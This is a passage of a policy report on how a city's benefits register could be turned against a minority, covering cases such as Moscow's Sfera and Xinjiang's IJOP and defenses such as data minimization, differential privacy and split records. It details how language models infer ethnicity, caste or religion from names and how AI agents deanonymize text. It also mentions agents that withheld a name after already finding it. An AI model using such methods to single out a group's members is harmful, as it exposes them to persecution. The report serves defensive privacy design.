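An elected government with new aims may be the most capable of misusing the system, because it gets every power lawfully. It can issue orders, change the laws that authorize them, enter buildings it already owns, and pay for new software from the normal budget.

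Invaders get physical access at once and can rule by decree, but they don't know the system and can rewrite its software only if staff or a supplier help. The Taliban were in this position when they took over Afghanistan in 2021 and biometric files came within their reach. After a coup, the new rulers control the ministries and can issue orders, though some officials may question whether those orders are valid. The technical staff are more likely to still be working there than after an invasion, which makes rewriting the software easier.

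Another agency can obtain data through a legal order or just a request. It normally gets a copy of the data without control of the software, as when US tax officials passed data to immigration enforcement. A permanent connection is more dangerous because the agency can then search without asking each time.

Zealous staff cannot issue legal orders, but they already have access to the system. A caseworker can look people up one by one, and an administrator can export the whole register or change the code. Staff can also be led to misuse their access for money. The journalist Umberto Bacchi describes a volunteer for a Russian digital rights group who answered an advertisement offering access to Moscow's face recognition cameras. She paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent her own photograph. Two days later she received a list of the addresses where cameras had spotted her over the previous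 month.

A supplier can rewrite the software through an ordinary update and may hold the data on its own servers. It has no authority over the city, but it may have to follow orders from its home government.

Captors can also combine routes. In the Netherlands the invasion supplied the orders, and Lentz's inspectorate supplied the skill.

### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues looked for the design and management choices that make AI systems useful for repression. They compared Flock Safety's license plate cameras in the United States, British police vans with live face recognition, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck model for detecting welfare fraud, Israel's Lavender, Moscow's Sfera, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police platform in Xinjiang. They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, development, integration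 with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. They looked for features that supported any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule, drawn from political science.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Where Sania and colleagues found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coercive capacity | The executive's control over force and other compulsion | All except SlimmeCheck |
| Accountability erosion | Removing or weakening oversight | Flock, British vans, Lavender, Sfera |
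| Symbolic safeguards | Checks that exist without real enforcement | Flock, Lavender |
| Information control | Monopolizing or manipulating information, including by surveillance | IJOP, Sfera |
| Anticipatory repression | Coercing or intimidating people before they act | IJOP, Sfera |
| Boundary control | Categories that shut groups out of rights and politics | IJOP, Lavender, SlimmeCheck |

The researchers found no clean division between the enabling features in democracies and those in autocracies, although they had expected significant differences. For example, the American, British, Chinese and Russian systems all drew on many linked databases. The researchers also found risks in both centralized and fragmented systems. Fewer people can veto a use of a centralized system, while in a fragmented one it may be unclear who is responsible.

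Based on the table, the type of government still seems to matter. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones. Only two of the systems come from autocracies, too few to settle the question. The absence of symbolic safeguards from the Chinese and Russian rows may also reflect how little outsiders know about the safeguards there.

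SlimmeCheck is the closest of the six to the example city's register, and it is the only one that officials formally dismantled. In testing, it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. City officials dropped it after a series of bias audits, citing evaluation data that showed it performing worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues recommend setting limits on acceptable results before a pilot begins, so that officials can withdraw a system without losing face. This works for a system that fails at its stated job, but it wouldn't stop one that works well and later comes under someone else's control.

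Sania and colleagues relied on public sources, most of which they examined in one month in 2025. They left features that counteract abuse for later work and had no comparison group of similar systems that nobody misused. The study therefore can't show which features make abuse more likely or what would have prevented it, but its ten stages are still a useful list of places to ask questions.

### Sfera: a change to the watchlist

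Sfera and the Moscow metro's face payment system are separate, although Sania and colleagues describe them as the same system. Biometric Update's *Moscow Metro biometric payment system hits 320,000 users amid surveillance fears* identifies Sfera as a surveillance system that works through the metro's security cameras. It became fully operational in September 2020, and the authorities presented it as a way to find criminals and missing children, according to *Russia*, a report from the press freedom organization IPI. The payment service, Face Pay, opened in October 2021, according to *Surveillance of the population* from the EU's asylum agency, EUAA.

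Sfera was therefore a policing tool from the start, but the police changed whom they used it to find. Moscow officials said that in July 2021 the metro's system had detected 221 people from a list of wanted criminal suspects, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021). The following year, police used face recognition in the metro to detain people who might protest. The Russian human rights group OVD-Info counted 141 such detentions in *Repressions in Russia in 2022* (2022). They took place on three public holidays and on the day in September when the Kremlin held its signing ceremony for the annexation of Ukrainian territory.

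Reuters' 2023 investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* includes interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All but one understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said that officials had mentioned Sfera. Police arrived within seconds or minutes of a match and held people for 10 minutes to 18 hours. At least 12 signed a statement promising not to protest or acknowledging that they had received a warning. None of the 29 faced charges. Police stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in a square with an anti-war poster, in the metro on his way to a protest and again that day on his way home. They detained him in the metro again in June, August and September.

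The photographs used for matching came from sources other than Face Pay. IPI reports that the authorities draw on passport databases and local administrative files. Sfera recognized the journalist Pyotr Ivanov from a picture his news outlet had posted on Telegram. The officers who stopped him did not know why the system had flagged him. None of these accounts links a detention to a photograph a rider had supplied for payment, so declining to use Face Pay probably protected nobody.

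Turning such a system on protesters may require only adding names to a watchlist, without new cameras or software. In some cases police admitted that people were on the wanted list because of earlier prosecutions over protests, according to OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023). A threat model should therefore treat a watchlist as a separate component and state who can add a name, on what grounds, and who outside the police can see the additions.

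Face Pay is still a risk for the future. Moscow's mayor said in October 2026 that more than a million people had registered (Moskva News Agency, *Собянин*), and by December face payment was running in every working metro in Russia, according to Vedomosti's *Никитин* (2026). A metro technology official said in an interview that even the system's own staff cannot see riders' photographs, because the system works with a long vector computed from the face (Popov, 2026, *Эксперт рассказал об уровне защищенности биометрической системы в метро Москвы*). That would protect riders from a curious employee but not from an operator under orders, because the vector is what the software needs to find a face in a crowd. A law that took effect at the end of 2022 already requires institutions to transfer biometric data to the state, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial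 recognition surveillance system*.

### IJOP: many files and simple rules

IJOP was built for security from the beginning, not adapted from a welfare system, but it shows how little analysis a hostile operator needs once it has joined enough files. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a German security company reverse-engineered the app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The app collects details as specific as the color of a person's car and their height in centimeters, and links them to the person's national identity card number. The platform also tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors electricity use and visits to gas stations.

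The platform flags people for reasons such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming more electricity than "normal", or leaving their registered area without permission. Officials then decide whom to investigate and detain. Human Rights Watch never connected to the central servers, so it could not determine from the app exactly how the platform selected people.

A leaked spreadsheet lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and gives a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) explains how researchers checked the list, partly by finding relatives abroad who recognized 18 of the names. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. The list gives terrorism or extremism as the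 reason for only about a tenth of the detainees, and about four in five of those were detained because of something a relative had done.

The example city shows why crude rules are enough. Suppose a new government joins ten files to the register and writes one rule for each, such as flagging anyone who makes a foreign phone call or uses a lot of electricity. If each rule flags 1% of residents, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, are flagged at least once. Officials then have around 96,000 suspects to choose from. They can detain the people they already wanted to detain and cite the computer's output as the reason.

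Better explanations or a human check would not have fixed the problem in Xinjiang. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, list black-box inference and the lack of a human in the loop among the features that make such systems politically dangerous. But in Xinjiang the reasons were short enough to fit in a spreadsheet cell, and officials evaluated the people whom the platform flagged. One official told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led them to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbors. Later, officials who were tired or troubled by conscience asked leading questions so they could record that everything was fine. The app discourages such resistance by scoring officials on the tasks they complete.

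By 2018 and 2019, officials in other parts of the government were also using the data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose people for labor transfers to factories elsewhere in China. A designer should expect data to flow the other way too, because a benefits office that comes to depend on a security platform gains a reason to keep supplying it with data.

### The example city's threat model

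The table applies this to the benefits register. A real threat model would have more rows and name the exact fields and accounts involved.

| Possible abuser | Goal | Data and help needed | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New national government | Detain the 20,000 | Language, birthplace or notes to list them; current addresses; one administrator | An order to record ethnicity or count a group by block |
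| Occupying army | Detain the 20,000 | A full copy of the register and staff who know it | A military threat; after the invasion it is too late |
| National police | Keep known protesters off the streets | Photographs, templates and the visit log | A request for a permanent connection |
| Caseworker helping a militia | Find particular families | Addresses, one search at a time | Searches with no open case behind them |
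| Software supplier | Copy data for a new owner or its home government | Remote access or backups | A change of ownership, or an update nobody ordered |

A warning sign is useful only if someone outside the operator can see it and has already agreed what to do. The search log would show the caseworker's searches, but the city's IT department holds it. In Moscow, the detentions may have been the first public sign that the watchlist had changed. So the threat model should assign each sign to a person or body that the operator can't easily dismiss, and specify an action, such as cutting the nightly address feed. Members of the minority should also help write the threat model, since they are likely to know which data fields would identify them.

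Publishing the full document would give an abuser some instructions, but an administrator already knows most of them. The city can therefore publish the table and restrict the technical details.

To compare designs, the city can record for each row how many people would have to cooperate, how long the job would take, and what share of the targets the abuser would find. For the first row, one administrator acting alone could now search on preferred language and birthplace and have a list with addresses by the end of the afternoon. The share of targets found would depend on how well those fields stand in for the trait that the register leaves out.

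## Deciding what to record, and what AI can infer from the rest

One administrator in the example city could list much of the minority in an afternoon by searching on preferred language and birthplace. The most direct remedy is to stop recording those fields. Data minimization means collecting only the data that a stated purpose requires and keeping them only as long as it requires them. For Seltzer and Anderson, "the ultimate safeguard" is not to gather or save data that tie a person to a vulnerable group. Staff can't hand over information that nobody recorded, even if ordered to. But officials may be able to infer a person's group from names, addresses and ordinary writing, and language models have made this easy.

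### Which fields to leave out

According to Seltzer and Anderson, the Netherlands dropped religion from its census and population register after the Second World War. But Dutch censuses still counted people by religion in 1960 and 1971, so the change can't have been complete or permanent.

In France, Article 31 of the data protection act of 6 January 1978, as Seltzer and Anderson quote it, prohibited storing personal data on a computer if they related "directly or indirectly" to racial origins, political, philosophical or religious opinions, or union membership. The original article made an exception for people who expressly agreed, which left room for voluntary surveys. The word "indirectly" could cover even surnames, since they can indicate someone's origins. No benefits office can work without surnames, so somebody has to decide which indirect signs count.

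For each field in the register, a designer can ask which decision depends on it and whether a less revealing value would be enough. The answers for the example city might look like this.

| Field | What the office uses it for | Smaller alternative | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birthplace | Confirming identity at enrollment | Check the document and record only that the check took place | Harder to tell apart two people with the same name and birth date |
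| Date of birth | Age limits for benefits | Birth year, plus the date of the next change in entitlement | More errors in matching records |
| Preferred language | Letters | Residents choose a language each time they open a letter online | People without internet access may get letters they can't read |
| Household members | Calculating payments | Number of adults and children | Double claims are harder to spot |
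| Caseworkers' notes | Explaining decisions | Tick boxes, with free text deleted once the time for appeal has passed | Residents have to explain their situation again |

Starting from the purpose also gives some protection to groups that nobody expected to be targeted, such as people with an advanced education. An office that records only what it uses to calculate a payment has no reason to record anyone's degree.

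### Whether a sample would do, and how coarse to make the values

To decide how many interpreters to hire, the city needs only a rough count of the people who speak the minority's language, so it doesn't have to ask everyone. A random survey of 10,000 residents would include about 200 members of the minority and put the group's size between about 17,300 and 22,700, with 95% confidence, which is close enough for a budget. If a hostile government seized the answers with names attached, it would have the names of about 1% of the group.

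How the city draws the sample affects how much the sample reveals about small areas. Seltzer and Anderson think that surveys concentrated in selected clusters of households are of limited use for planning operations, but that an evenly spread sample of register entries could be useful if the results cover small areas. In the example city, a one-in-ten sample would include about 40 people from a block of 400, enough to show that a large share of the block belongs to the minority, while a one-in-a-hundred sample would include about four.

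Less precise values protect people in files without names, such as extracts for researchers. Suppose 1,000,000 residents are spread evenly over 100 wards, and their birth dates evenly over 80 years. Date of birth, sex and ward then give 5.84 million combinations, and about 84% of residents have a combination that no one else shares. If the extract has only the year of birth instead, there are 16,000 combinations, each shared by about 62 people. These figures are invented, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar US estimate by Latanya Sweeney that zip code, birth date and sex could single out 87% of the population. Less precise birth dates give much less protection against the operator, who already has the names.

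### Differential privacy

Tables can reveal facts about individuals even when every figure in them is a total. If a city reports that a ward has 41 members of a minority, and later that 40 of them are under 90, anyone who knows the ward's only resident aged 90 or older can infer that this person belongs to the minority.

Differential privacy limits what such comparisons can reveal. Let *M* be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a published result. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results:

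*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*

Including or leaving out one person can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. One person changes a count by at most one, so the city can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the factor is 1.65, and the noise stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. The city's total of 20,000 hardly changes. The 41 and 40 might become 38 and 43, which reveals very little about the 90-year-old. The protection weakens as the city publishes more, because the values of ε add up. Ten such tables could bring the total to 5 and the factor to 148.

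This guarantee covers what published statistics reveal about one person, but it doesn't hide where a group lives. A block with 80 minority members might appear in the table with 77 or 84, and either number would be accurate enough for police planning a raid. The guarantee also doesn't cover the original file, which the operator still has. Barez and colleagues hope that large-scale differential privacy will reduce what a state gains from each extra record, though they accept that an adversary can combine leaked totals with other information. Against a hostile operator, this seems realistic only if the noise is added before the operator receives the data.

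Randomized response, an old survey technique, does this. Each resident privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A member of the minority says "yes" with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%, so the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If all 1,000,000 residents take part, about 15,000 members and 245,000 others say "yes". The city can subtract the expected false answers and estimate the size of the group to within about 1,700 people. A government that seized the file would get 260,000 names, of which only about 6% belong to members of the minority. The method fails if the city keeps asking the same people with fresh coin flips, because averaging each person's answers reveals the true one.

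The best-known user of differential privacy was the US Census Bureau, which announced in December 2018 that it would use the method, according to Columbia Gorge News, and applied it to the results of the 2020 Census. The bureau can no longer use it for new statistics, because the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in force since 4 June 2026, bans "noise infusion" from everything the bureau publishes. The preferred alternative is coarsening, such as rounding or grouping, and the bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers synthetic data and the older practice of record swapping, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Statistics already published stay as they are. The bureau plans to release a demonstration of its new methods for the 2030 Census in mid-2027.

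Supporters of the ban want accurate numbers. Benjamin Osborne, a legal fellow at the Center for Renewing America, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction" (quoted in Columbia Gorge News). The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), expects less privacy, less usable data, or both. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) explains that noise allowed the bureau to publish more about small places and populations, so the ban may lead to fewer figures for some small areas. Fewer block-level tables would incidentally make raids harder to plan from public data.

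The order leaves the confidentiality law in place and doesn't open anyone's census answers, but it shows how easily a parent department can end this kind of protection. Because the noise was only in the published figures, a government can also publish new figures from the original answers. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, released a strategy document in 2025 about reissuing the 2020 results without differential privacy and without noncitizens, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

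### How long to keep logs

Suppose that payments, card checks and office visits in the example city produce two log entries per resident per week. If the city deletes entries after 90 days, the log holds about 26 million of them, or 26 per person. Under the city's present limit of two years, it holds about 209 million, and under a five-year limit it would hold about 520 million. A state could realistically choose five years, since Barez and colleagues list retention of up to five years under the British and French laws on bulk interception of communications.

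The longer log also reveals regular habits, which stand out only over time. Suppose members of the minority never use their cards on their weekly day of rest, while everyone else uses theirs at random through the week. In a seven-day log, about three-quarters of the other residents would also have no entry on that day, so the gap would be almost useless for identifying members. A 90-day log includes about 13 such days, and only 2.4% of the others would miss them all by chance. A search for people with no entries on those days would return the 20,000 members and about 24,000 others. Over five years, practically nobody else would have the same gap, and the log would identify the minority about as well as a field for religion. Real habits are messier, but even 90 days may be too long to keep the entries.

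The useful limit for keeping log entries is the time staff take to find most errors and fraud. After that, the city can delete the entries and keep daily totals for each office, which are enough to plan opening hours. It has to delete the entries from backups on the same schedule, or copies will remain. Someone who takes control of the system can switch deletion off, but has to wait for a longer history to build up.

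### Guessing the missing field

If the example city's register had a field for the minority, one query would list all 20,000 members. Without that field, officials would have to infer membership from proxies such as names and addresses. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier using these proxies identifies 80% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would list 16,000 members and 9,800 others, so 62% of the list would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, the list would include 980 of them and be 94% correct. Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter this much because other residents outnumber the minority by 49 to 1.

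Researchers in the United States usually make such guesses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines how common a surname is in each group with the make-up of the area where the person lives:

*P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | group) × P(group | area)*

If 1% of the minority and 0.01% of other residents have a particular surname, the probability that someone with that surname belongs to the minority depends on where they live. In the blocks where half the minority lives, one resident in five is a member, and the probability is 96%. Elsewhere in the city, only about 1% of residents are members, and the probability falls to 52%. A published table of counts by block can therefore improve a guess about whether each resident belongs to the minority.

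BISG needs a table of surnames by group, which few countries have. Language models have learned much of the same information from ordinary text. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models a person's name and county or region and asked them to pick a group from a list. The main test used 10,000 Florida voters who had stated their race when they registered, 2,500 from each of four racial groups. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash got 83.8% right, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also used first and middle names. Without the county, Gemini got 82.8%. Memorized voter files don't seem to explain the result, because the models kept their advantage in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their files publicly.

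Dasanaike also tested Gemini on religion and caste, where the results varied much more.

| People tested | Groups to choose from | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lebanese voters, 500 from each sect | Seven largest religious sects | 66.5% |
| Armenian Orthodox voters among them | The same | 97.2% |
| Greek Catholic voters among them | The same | 34.2% |
| 131 Indian politicians elected from reserved seats | Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes | 99.2% |
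| People in land records from Bihar, India | Four caste categories | 75.3% |
| Village council heads in Rajasthan, India | Four caste categories | 57.7% |

The differences come mostly from the names. Surnames often indicate caste in Bihar but often don't in Rajasthan. Models also did poorly with Indigenous Costa Ricans who have Spanish names. Better AI may not help much in such cases, because a name that two groups share can't be used to tell them apart. Newer models were not reliably more accurate in the American tests either. Religion can be easier to infer from names in India. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) reports sorting names into Hindu and non-Hindu with 95.7% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it may seem, because a program that labeled every Indian a Hindu would be right about 80% of the time.

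These accuracy figures don't apply directly to a minority of 2%, because most of the test samples had equal numbers from each group. Gemini correctly identified 81.7% of Florida's Black voters, close to the 80% assumed for the example city, but it misclassified 11.6% of White voters. If a third of those errors placed people in the targeted minority, a list for the example city would contain about 16,300 members of the minority and 37,900 other people, so only 30% of it would be correct. The assumed false alarm rate of 1% is therefore optimistic for a group whose names resemble the majority's.

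For a group with distinctive names, a false-positive rate of 1% may be about right. Yezidis are 1.2% of Armenia's population, and Gemini's guesses about individual voters put their share at 1.0%. Even if every one of those guesses was wrong, Gemini flagged at most about 1% of the other voters. This is suggestive at most, because the sample may have been small. An earlier version of *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike 2026) used samples of 500 voters per country for such comparisons, and 1% of 500 is five people.

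A hostile operator would also have more to go on than a name and a county. In the earlier version, adding information such as party registration raised accuracy in the American test to 86.7%. The example city's register lists language, birthplace and household members, so officials who identify one person can add the relatives. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) shows how to get reliable probabilities from lists of typical surnames written by a language model. The method is designed to measure racial disparities where nobody recorded race, but the same probabilities would let officials rank suspects and start with the names they are surest about.

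A government doesn't need a commercial model to do this, because eleven of the models that beat standard BISG in all four American states have openly available weights and can run on its own machines. Dasanaike also had Gemini label about 1,200 names and used them to train a model small enough for an ordinary computer, which raised that model's accuracy from 7.3% to 75.7%. In the January version, Dasanaike points out that the approach gets around legal bans on collecting ethnic data, as in France. This helps social scientists, but anyone else with a list of names could use the approach the same way.

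### Putting names to anonymous text

Free text can identify people even after their names are removed. In an anonymous complaint to the city, a research interview or a post on a local forum, a resident may mention a job, two children and a recent operation. The register makes such text easier to trace because it gives a searcher a list of candidates and records many of the same details about them.

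Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can match anonymized accounts to real people. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and stripped out names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

A larger test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model summarized what each user had revealed. A search then found the 100 most similar accounts for each profile, and further models chose the best match, checked it and gave a confidence score. When Lermen and colleagues required 99% of the accepted matches to be right, the program found 45.1% of the people. A method from before language models, which compares fixed attributes such as employer and city,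 found 0.1%. If only 90% of accepted matches had to be right, they estimate that the program would still find about 45% of the people among a million candidates, the number in the example city's register.

As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) had a similar problem. Its 822 synthetic interviews were based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the five best setups each identified the person behind 47% to 48% of them. When Wen and Li tried 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide to the risk for an ordinary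 person with little about them online.

Removing more names helped only a little. Wen and Li masked the named entities in a sample of transcripts that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already found it during its search, and a hostile operator would not give the instruction.

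Models also do well at identifying people from few clues. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a contest. In the test with the least information, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. More text makes identification easier. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they had discussed, the program identified 3.1% of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. Deleting old notes and complaints therefore protects people much as deleting old log entries does.

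### Whether mistakes restrain a persecutor

A company might reject a list that was 62% correct. It is less clear that a persecutor would. There is little direct evidence, but the arrest quotas in Xinjiang and the hurried checks of Lavender's targets suggest that some operators accept errors that a careful police force would not.

Persecutors who do want accuracy can have clerks check the classifier's list. At five minutes per file, one clerk could read the 25,800 flagged files in slightly more than a year, while reading the whole register in a year would take 42 clerks. Persecutors can also order people to report themselves, as the occupiers of the Netherlands did.

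Mistakes probably restrain a persecutor most when the people wrongly seized have influence, or when courts still demand proof. A field in an official register is hard to dispute, but anyone flagged because of a surname can say the computer is wrong, even if it flagged them correctly. Leaving the field out also benefits the 4,000 members whom the classifier misses, mainly people with ordinary names who live outside the minority's neighborhoods. But it shifts some of the danger to the 9,800 residents on the list who are not members.

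The city can find out how large these effects are by attacking its own register before anyone else does. An outside group could recruit volunteers from the minority and about 2,000 other residents, have an openly available model guess from their records who belongs to the minority, and destroy the answers afterward. With only a few hundred other residents, the test couldn't distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1% with much confidence. With 2,000, the first rate would produce about 20 false alarms and the second about two. Repeating the test with a different field removed each time would show which fields reveal the most. If removing the preferred language reduces the share of minority members found from 90% to 60%, the city has a strong reason to stop recording it. If the share stays at 90% whatever the city removes, the names alone are enough to identify members, and leaving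 out fields will protect few people.

### What leaving data out costs

People who might be targeted often want the state to count them. In September 2026, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of census users, wrote to the US commerce secretary about new American Community Survey figures, which the ban on noise had delayed indefinitely. The signatories, including organizations representing Arab, Asian and Latino Americans, asked for timely publication because communities need the data to assess needs and allocate money.

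A government can also leave out data for reasons other than protecting people. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) describes three changes for the 2030 Census that the White House budget office was reviewing in October. One would roll back the standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity, and another would add a citizenship question. Together they could make racial discrimination harder to measure while showing more precisely where noncitizens live.

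The loss is easy to see in an audit. The auditors of Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck could show that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often only because they could tell who those people were. Guessing the trait is a poor substitute if the auditor puts each person in a single group. Chasalow and colleagues derive the resulting error for two groups in one area, on the assumption that names have no effect of their own on the outcome:

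*estimated gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)*

Here *a* is the share of people placed in the minority who don't belong to it, and *b* is the share of people placed outside it who do. Suppose the example city rejects 30% of claims from the minority and 20% from everyone else, a gap of 10 percentage points. With the classifier that is 62% correct, *a* is 0.38 and *b* is 0.004, so the auditor finds a gap of only about 6 points. Using each person's probability instead of a yes-or-no label can remove most of this error. In Florida, assigning every voter to their most likely group overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities was off by 1.4 points. An auditor can infer people's groups once and delete the results, but the city will then have people who know how to do it again.

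Another way to test for discrimination is to send the office applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This requires no data about real residents, but it works only for decisions that an invented applicant can trigger.

A separate voluntary survey keeps the trait out of the register. It can ask people which group they belong to and how the benefits office treated them, without passing the answers to the office. In France, the statistics office and the national demographic institute run *Trajectoires et Origines*, a survey that asks about parents' birthplaces and nationalities. The main drawback is that the people most afraid of the state are probably the least likely to answer.

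The survey may also be too small to detect a gap. If the example city surveys 10,000 claimants, about 200 will belong to the minority, and the estimated gap in rejection rates will have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The survey would probably detect a gap of 10 points but could easily miss one of 5. A larger survey would be more precise, but the city should then destroy the link between names and answers as soon as the interviews are finished, because a big enough survey with names attached is another register of the minority.

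## Splitting the data between holders

An office can leave a field out of its records only if it can do without that fact. The example city has to know where people live and how much it pays them, so it must next decide who should keep those records. Decentralization means keeping data with several holders, or with the people themselves, so that no single holder has all of it. *Digital identity architectures* (Mole, Chalstrey and colleagues, 2023) places a central database at one extreme and data that each person manages at the other, with many designs in between. The paper also supports deciding early, because it is hard to constrain what an organization does with personal data once it has collected them.

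### Three designs under one name

In a split by function, each agency keeps one kind of information about everyone. The example city's benefits office might hold payments, the housing office addresses, and the health service medical files. A government looking for the minority would then need a clue to who belongs to it from one agency and addresses from another, and a refusal by either would block the search for the whole city. But most agencies send letters, so they keep addresses of their own. If the benefits office has both preferred language and addresses, the government needs only that office.

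In a split by place, each local body keeps complete records of its own residents. A district that refuses to hand over its records protects only those residents. Suppose ten district offices hold records on 100,000 residents each, and half of a 20,000-person minority lives in blocks that all lie in one district. That office's file alone covers those 10,000 people and the members who live elsewhere in the district.

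Residents can also keep the data on their own phones or cards and show it when an office needs to check something, as with the digital credentials that the next section covers. To get the data, a hostile government would have to collect the devices one at a time or change the software on them.

Suppose each holder has a 30% chance of refusing an order, independently of the others. A single central office then has a 70% chance of handing over everything. If the government needs files from three agencies, the chance that all three comply is 0.7³, or 34%. If the register is split among ten districts, the government still gets 70% of residents' records on average, but its chance of getting all of them falls from 70% to about 3%, and its chance of getting none falls from 30% to almost zero.

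The assumption of independence does most of the work here, and it fails if the agencies all answer to one minister.

### Austria's separate numbers

An agency that wants to join two files will look first for a number that appears in both. Austria's E-Government Act of 2004 is meant to prevent such matches by giving each person a different number in each area of government, such as taxes or health. The scheme has four steps.

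1. Each resident has a number in the central register of residents.
2. A government authority encrypts that number with a secret key. The result is the person's source number, which agencies may not keep in their files.
3. The authority adds a short code for the sector, such as SA for taxes or GH for health, and puts the combination through a one-way function. This is a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse.
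4. The agency stores only the output:

*sector identifier = H(source number, sector code)*

The same person therefore has unrelated identifiers in the tax and health files, and a clerk who has one cannot work out the other. Agencies can still exchange data when the law allows it. The tax office can store a person's health identifier in an encrypted form that only the health sector can decrypt, and send it with a question about that person.

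The protection against the state as a whole is much weaker. Whoever controls the authority's secret key and the register of residents can calculate everyone's identifier in every sector. With about nine million residents and a few dozen sectors, this takes a few hundred million short calculations, which an ordinary laptop could finish in minutes. Austria already joins files lawfully in a similar way. Since 2011 its statistics office has compiled the census by linking administrative registers through an identifier for the statistics sector.

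The scheme has also become more centralized. Each person's citizen card used to store the source number. With ID Austria, the login system that replaced the phone signature in December 2023, a central government service now supplies the right sector identifier. Some sectors also still share an older number. Austrian tax forms ask for the social insurance number that doctors and hospitals use.

### Matching people without a shared number

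Even with a perfect set of separate numbers, the files still contain people's other details. If the example city has 100 postcodes, birth date, sex and postcode give 5.84 million combinations, the same as in the research extract with 100 wards, so about 84% of residents again have a combination no one else shares.

If the tax and health files both record these three details correctly, a simple program can pair the records of about 840,000 people.

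Real files contain typing errors and old addresses, so analysts usually score possible pairs instead of requiring an exact match. In the standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, every detail that agrees multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person. The multiplier is the chance that the detail agrees when the records belong to the same person, divided by the chance that it agrees by coincidence. The values below are invented but plausible, and assume, as before, that birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years.

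| Detail | Agrees if same person | Agrees by coincidence | Odds multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | 97% | 1 in 29,200 | 28,300 |
| Sex | 99% | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| Postcode | 90% | 1 in 100 | 90 |
| Surname | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 950 |
| First name | 95% | 1 in 200 | 190 |

A tax record has one true match among 1,000,000 health records, so the odds that a random pair belongs to the same person start at about 1 to 1,000,000. Agreement on birth date, sex and postcode raises them to about 5 to 1 in favor, and if the surname agrees too, they are about 4,800 to 1. Moving house does little to prevent a match. A different postcode divides the odds by about ten, but they are still about 1,000 to 1 in favor if the first name and surname both match. The method treats the details as independent, so it can confuse twins, or a father and son with the same name if one birth date is wrong, but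 these cases are a small fraction of the population.

The second file can also be a public record. In 20 American states, anyone can get the voter registration file with a simple public request, according to CBS News' *Trump claimed China collected 220 million U.S. voter registration files*.

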